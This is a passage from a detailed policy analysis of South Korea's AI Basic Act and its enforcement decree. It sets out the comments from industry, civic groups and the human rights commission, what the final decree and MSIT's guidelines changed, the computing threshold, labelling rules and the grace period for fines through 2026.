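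That is hard to reconcile with the Act's reference to fundamental rights, but monitoring a factory is not clearly one of the listed areas either. The lawyer Lee thinks the area that covers hiring and credit screening could include staff appraisals and promotions, but a robot that only monitors people does not make those decisions. MSIT could not cite the limits of a decree here, because the Act expressly allowed it to add areas. Its reason was the policy of minimum regulation.

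In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jongdeok of the Progressive Party and ten other opposition lawmakers proposed an amendment to expand the list to include AI that significantly affects job placement, work allocation and personnel management, according to An Sejun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, compared the Act with the EU's, which bans some systems, and gave facial recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as examples. The EU bans have exceptions, particularly for the police, but Oh was right that the Korean Act bans nothing. The decree could not have added a ban, but it could have put emotion recognition on the high-impact list, as the human rights commission later proposed.

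Some privacy professionals were just as critical. In an opinion piece about the September draft, Min, a privacy counsel, argued that the government had neutralised the law. Min said that the grace period for fines delayed the law's consequences and that its reach was narrowed by the unchanged high-impact list, the high computing threshold, the relief for service providers and the high bar for requiring foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. Min even saw the change of name from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee as a shift from oversight to growth.

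The argument about narrow scope is persuasive, but Min overstated some of the details. The September draft did not set a "multi-year" grace period, because MSIT had not yet chosen a length. Min also wrote that the relief for service providers freed most businesses that use AI without building it, but many of those businesses, including the employer in the hiring example, are users and already had no duties.

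For the same reason, earlier fines would have done little to help the rejected applicant. MSIT could have fined the service company, but the employer would not have violated the Act. Min instead expected meaningful oversight to come from privacy law, which has an established regulator. That may be true for misuse of personal data, but in hiring, privacy law's rules on automated decisions apply only when the decision is fully automated.

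### The human rights commission's opinion

Before the draft decree appeared, the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body that advises on human rights, asked the National Assembly to be cautious about a bill to suspend some of the Act's regulatory duties. MLex reported the request on 1 September in *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The commission disagreed with BSA, which wanted the duties suspended. MSIT refused to suspend them, as Yoo (2025) reported in December in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

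The commission's opinion on the decree came at the very end of the comment period. Fifteen organisations dated it to 21 December in their joint statement of 29 December, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The exact day is a little uncertain, because the same statement puts the start of the legislative notice four days late. As the organisations summarised it, the commission made eight recommendations:

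1. Specify further high-impact areas, including at least systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
2. Add protection for affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants, to the duties of high-impact operators.
3. Restrict the exemption for defence and national security AI, and have the National AI Strategy Committee deliberate on exclusions.
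4. Lower the computing threshold for the safety duties from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.
5. Require operators to keep records for ten years instead of five, and replace a duty to "make efforts to cooperate" with a duty to cooperate.
6. Make impact assessments check a system's intended purpose, require them before significant changes in function as well, and give public bodies a legal basis for requesting related documents.
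7. Delete the exceptions to MSIT's investigations, because the Act does not authorise them.
8. Include human rights experts in the National AI Strategy Committee in balance with industry and technical experts, and let them take part in impact assessments and in writing guidelines.

The third recommendation concerned a part of the draft that industry had largely ignored. The Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, and the draft let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the head of the national police decide which systems qualify. The police's role is the most troubling, because the Act lists criminal investigation as a high-impact area and the police could exempt one of their own systems by calling it a security tool. The principle of minimum regulation does little to justify this arrangement, because a second opinion from the committee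 would add no burden for private companies that sell ordinary AI products.

The commission wanted the EU's computing threshold. The organisations wrote that nothing in Korea currently reached 10^26 operations. The organisations may have meant only models developed in Korea, since CCIA expected the threshold to apply to American companies. More models would have met a lower threshold, but each would still have had to meet the draft notice's two other conditions.

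Longer record-keeping matters because people often discover discrimination or a wrong diagnosis years later. As an example of missing records, Jang cited Iruda, a Korean chatbot trained on private messages. When the privacy regulator asked how many of the people in the chatbot's data were under 14, the developer said it did not know because it had not recorded this.

The commission's reasoning in its seventh recommendation implied that if MSIT could not use the decree to add duties that the Act does not authorise, it could not use it to add exceptions to its own investigations either. MSIT had a practical reason for the exceptions, since companies feared false complaints. But one exception covered complaints made for private gain, which might include a complaint from a rejected applicant who wanted compensation.

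The sixth and eighth recommendations would have changed who judges the effects of AI on rights. Jang complained that MSIT kept the budget and staff for impact assessments to itself and its affiliated agencies, and shut out the commission. She also said that the draft rules covered privacy and discrimination but omitted social rights, such as the rights to health and fair working conditions. She thought a technology ministry could handle security threats well but needed the commission's help with rights.

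The commission's support gave the groups' demands official weight, but the commission and the groups made similar demands partly because they had worked together before. Jang's institute had urged the commission for years to take a position on AI and had contributed research to its 2022 AI guidelines.

The fifteen organisations that endorsed the opinion ranged well beyond digital rights:

- the public-sector and transport union KPTU and the National Health Insurance Workers' Union;
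- the Digital Justice Network, the Institute for Digital Rights, and the Joint Committee for Freedom of Expression and Against Media Repression;
- the Digital Information Committee of MINBYUN, an association of progressive lawyers, and the Democratic Legal Studies Association;
- PSPD (참여연대), a large civic watchdog, the Korean House for International Solidarity, Cultural Action and Media Christian Solidarity;
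- the Consumers Union of Korea and the Seoul YMCA's Citizen's Mediation Center;
- two human rights education centres, Deul and ONDA.

The organisations doubted that MSIT would take the comments seriously. The ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, and they inferred that it was meant mainly for industry. They admitted that this was a guess based on how they felt MSIT had treated them before, since the discussion was not public.

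The ministry's own summary of the comments further supports their doubts. According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), on the same day MSIT named the five subjects that had drawn the most attention: the definition of AI businesses and their different duties, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the responsibilities of high-impact operators. Protection for job applicants and patients could come under the last of these, but the defence exemption and the exceptions to investigations fit none of them.

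## What the final decree changed and what it left alone

On 24 December 2025, two days after the comment period closed, MSIT announced that it would finalise the decree with only minor amendments. According to MLex's summary of the statement, the ministry listed the five subjects that drew the most comments. It said it would try to reflect as many of the main points as possible in later notices and guidelines, and it promised a support team of experts, partly to help smaller businesses. Yoo reported that the ministry refused to suspend the Act's duties but pledged flexible enforcement.

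MSIT had known most of BSA's objections since October. But the human rights commission's opinion on the decree dates from 21 December, so the ministry decided within about three days that the opinion did not warrant major changes.

The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it came into force the next day, except for provisions on digital medical devices, which took effect on 24 January.

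### Does the decree contain the duties?

Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes the signed decree as having no provisions on transparency, safety or enforcement. According to the entry, the decree only sets starting dates and gives the National AI Strategy Committee a new legal basis.

This is almost certainly a mistake. The law firm Shin & Kim's guide to the Act and the decree, *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), cites Article 23 of the decree for notices and labels, Article 24 for safety, Articles 25, 27 and 28 for high-impact AI, and Article 29 for domestic representatives. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the latter published by a privacy professionals' association, also describe duties and thresholds under the decree.

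The Digital Policy Alert entry cites only Articles 1 to 6 of the supplementary provisions, the part at the end of a Korean decree that covers commencement and transition. The entry probably treats that part as the whole decree. It also marks the decree as "rejected", while a second Digital Policy Alert entry marks the same decree as adopted and in force.

The decree is law, so Eichen makes a smaller error in calling both it and the guidelines "interpretive rather than legally binding". That description fits only the guidelines.

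### The November draft and the January decree compared

The articles on AI duties kept their order, but their numbers went up by one, so the labelling rule moved from Article 22 to Article 23. The table compares the main requests with the result. It relies on lawyers' and officials' paraphrases of the decree, which are better evidence of which rules survived than of small changes in wording.

| Subject | Main requests | Decree of January 2026 | Guidelines and enforcement policy |
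|---|---|---|---|
| Types of business | BSA and CCIA: separate duties for developers and service providers. Rights groups: duties for employers and hospitals | The same two types of operator; users still have no duties | A guideline explains when modifying a system turns a service provider into a developer |
| Transparency | BSA: no extra notice with machine-readable labels; an exemption for minor edits | Visible and machine-readable labels both allowed; deepfakes need a clear one | The guideline keeps the extra notice but is more flexible about output that stays inside a service |
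| Safety | BSA and ITIF: no computing threshold. Commission: 10^25 | 10^26, with two further conditions | A guideline explains how to measure computation |
| Confirming high-impact AI | CCIA: a faster procedure or protection from liability | Confirmation on request, with no sign of either | The test for high-impact AI is in a guideline |
| High-impact operators | BSA: delete the rule that treats some service providers as compliant. Commission: keep records for ten years; protect affected persons | The rule stays; records for five years; no reported duty towards affected persons | A guideline covers operators' responsibilities |
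| Domestic representative | BSA: count only sales to Korean users | Total sales still count; the condition about incidents changes | None |
| Investigations | BSA: court approval for inspections. Commission: no exceptions to investigations | No reported change | MSIT suspends nearly all investigations for at least a year |
| Fines | BSA: suspend the duties themselves | The Act's ceiling of 30 million won applies | MSIT suspends fines for at least a year |

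The clearest change is in the article on domestic representatives. Under the November draft, a foreign operator needed one if MSIT had asked it for data because of an incident. According to Shin & Kim, the final text instead requires one if the operator has been fined for violating a corrective order. A foreign company with few Korean customers could have met the old condition after one incident. Now MSIT must first issue an order, find that the company violated it, and impose a fine. The change helps smaller foreign companies, but it is hard to trace to a particular commenter, because BSA's main request on this article concerned how to count sales.

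### Developers, service providers and users

MSIT kept the basic division between developers, service providers and users and put the finer distinctions in guidelines. Lee Geunwoo, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explains them with examples in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026). A film company that uses AI to make special effects is a user, because its audience receives a film and not an AI product. The same company would become a service provider if it opened a chatbot for its customers.

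The guideline on high-impact AI also addresses BSA's complaint that it was unclear how much fine-tuning counted as a major change. The criteria are whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, whether the system's purpose is different, and whether its structure and functions are different. In Lee's reading, a company that adds prompts and a search of its own documents to a general-purpose model probably remains a service provider. A company becomes a developer if it retrains the model on its own data to assess loans, or if it pays someone else to build a system but controls the design. The test is fairly usable, though MSIT can rewrite it without going to the Cabinet.

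Article 27 still treats some service providers as compliant, even when the developer has done only part of the work. Lee reads this rule as leaving human oversight and record-keeping with the service provider. If MSIT reads it the same way, that removes BSA's most serious objection. The service provider must also be able to prove that the developer did the work.

That proof may be hard to get. The decree lets a service provider ask the developer for documents, but the developer only has to "make efforts" to cooperate. The human rights commission had wanted MSIT to replace that wording with a duty to cooperate. Lee advises companies to secure the documents by contract, which is easier for a bank than for a start-up that buys access to a large American model on standard terms.

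### Labels

MSIT kept the November rule on machine-readable labels, which BSA had asked it to withdraw. Jo Byeori reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (September 2026) that the guideline still requires operators who choose an invisible mark to give a separate notice.

The published guidance also gave operators more room in how they label output. According to the International Trade Administration, it distinguishes output that stays inside a service from output that people can download or share. A game or chatbot may use a logo, a pop-up or an on-screen explanation, while exported content needs a clearer label. The distinction makes sense because someone using a chatbot can see where the text comes from, unlike someone who receives a forwarded video.

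Companies that only use AI to make their own content have no duty to label it. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) classes a company that makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, for example, as a user. This reading helps the creative industries, but viewers may not be told that a video was made with AI. Although OpenAI must label the video when it supplies it, the Act does not require the video company to keep the label.

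BSA's request for an exemption for minor edits is now before the National Assembly. On 8 July 2026, Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed exempting simple editing help such as colour correction, An reported. Later that month, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed making developers responsible for machine-readable labels and service providers responsible for visible ones.

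### What counts as high-impact

The test for high-impact AI appears to have changed more than the decree did. The draft guideline had three steps, the last of which was to assess how much a system increased the existing risk. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), Lee Geunwoo describes a test with two stages: whether the system is used in one of the Act's areas, and whether its effect is serious enough. The second stage considers the extent, severity and frequency of the risk, the consequences of a malfunction and how much people actually intervene. Lee does not mention a comparison with the previous risk. If MSIT dropped that comparison, it removed what could have been a broad exemption for tools that replace risky human procedures, although the ministry might still consider the previous risk when judging seriousness.

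The company has to apply the test first. MSIT opened an online channel for confirmation requests when the Act took effect, but it tells operators to review their own systems and ask for confirmation only if doubt remains. Lee warns that a company should keep a record of its reasons even when it decides that a system is not high-impact, because the review is compulsory. Lee also tells companies to plan their launches around the wait for a reply. CCIA had wanted to spare clearly harmless services this delay.

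### The computing threshold in practice

Developers can estimate training computation by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For each parameter, a token takes about two operations to process and four more to work out how the model should change. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

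6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the human rights commission wanted for Korea, but less than a fifth of Korea's threshold of 10^26. To reach the Korean threshold, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 83 trillion training tokens at its present size.

This calculation is a theoretical estimate, one of the methods that MSIT's safety guideline describes. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* also lists statistical estimates and hardware logs. The choice of method matters mainly for models close to the threshold.

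According to Asia Business Daily, MSIT said in September 2025 that no model in Korea or abroad met the threshold but that it expected one to do so soon. MSIT does not appear to have named one since. Some of the largest American models released in 2026 have probably passed 10^26, because developers have kept increasing the computation they use. A leading model would easily meet the further condition about advanced technology, but its developer could dispute the condition about grave risk. The operator of a covered model must submit the results of its risk assessment and risk management to MSIT.

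On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed letting the state designate high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the current law lacks adequate safety management for such models.

### Fines, investigations and the grace period

MSIT changed its enforcement policy more than its decree. Its November promise covered only fines, but according to Shin & Kim, the policy that accompanied the Act also covers the investigations and corrective orders that worried BSA. That policy lasts at least a year, to 22 January 2027, and MSIT has not set an end date.

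During this time MSIT will investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, where AI has caused a serious social problem such as a death or a human rights violation. The exception could cover discrimination by a hiring tool, but MSIT decides which cases are serious enough.

BSA therefore got most of the practical effect of a suspension, although the duties still apply and customers may require compliance by contract. For now, MSIT is unlikely to act against an operator that ignores the rules but causes no serious harm. The new condition for domestic representatives will also rarely apply during the grace period, because it depends on a fine.

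The policy also lessens the urgency of the human rights commission's objection to the exceptions to investigations. MSIT defended these exceptions in September by saying that existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions would settle what counted as sufficient evidence or an improper complaint. With so few investigations, nobody is likely to test that defence soon.

Even when enforcement begins, the Act caps each fine at 30 million won. A large company would usually spend far more changing a product to comply with a corrective order.

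### Enquiries and confusion in 2026

Jo reported that MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 71% concerned either transparency (212) or whether a system was high-impact (117).

The figures show what companies ask about and don't measure how well they comply. Transparency probably comes first partly because it applies to every product with generative AI. Few companies sell anything that might be high-impact, so 117 questions about high-impact AI is a lot.

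Jo's article suggests that the labelling questions go back to the November change. Companies complained that invisible watermarks were hardly worth using if they had to add a notice anyway. An unnamed legal expert thought it would be more efficient to make model developers responsible for labels, because they have the technical means to embed invisible ones. Seon Jiwon, a law professor at Hanyang University, said people could reasonably disagree about what "significant impact" means, and that the test belongs in a statute or binding decree. Jeong Wonjun had asked for much the same in August 2025.

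By November there was also confusion about which companies the Act covers. Kim reported the lawyer Kang Jiwon's example of a bank that builds and uses its own AI to assess loan applications. Because its customers receive loans rather than AI, the bank could argue that it does not "provide" AI and is neither a developer nor a service provider. It would then have no duty to tell applicants about the system. Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the rules to exclude it.

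On the same day, Lee Geunwoo wrote in a column that a company may count as the developer of a screening model it has trained itself. Even then, the bank might rely on the decree's exception for internal work to avoid notifying applicants. This gap is serious because credit screening is one of the Act's own examples of high-impact AI, and two specialist lawyers still left the question open ten months after the Act took effect.

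Business groups have the opposite worry. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, proposed 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI for customers (Park Donghae, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). A clearer definition of "provide" would help both sides, but they would disagree about what it should be.

Kang also found it unclear whether insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring count as high-impact. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without meeting the legal test. This is sensible, and it suggests the Act can influence companies even where its duties may not apply.

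### The July 2026 revision and the next guideline

MSIT revised the decree in July 2026 but did not change the disputed rules. The National Assembly had amended the Act on 30 December 2025, mostly to promote AI, so the decree needed new details to match. MSIT published a draft on 21 May, took comments until 19 June and brought the revision into force on 21 July.

Shin & Kim's summary of the draft revision (2026) lists rules on public procurement, help with the cost of AI services, investment in start-ups, research institutes and groups that have difficulty using AI. It mentions no change to labelling, the computing threshold or the high-impact duties. It includes job seekers among the groups that can receive help paying for AI services, but the revision gives them no right to an explanation when a hiring tool rejects them.

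The revision also created a procedure to confirm that a product uses AI, so that public bodies can give it priority when they buy. This procedure is separate from the confirmation of high-impact AI, as Lee Kwangwook points out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), though companies could easily confuse the two.

MSIT is dealing with the high-impact criteria through its guidelines instead. In September 2026 it began revising the guidelines on how to identify high-impact AI and what its operators must do, to reduce confusion in fields such as health care and transport. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and plans to publish by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026). The grace period can also end as early as January. If MSIT doesn't publish the guidelines until the summer and doesn't extend the grace period, companies could face fines before they have the revised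 criteria.
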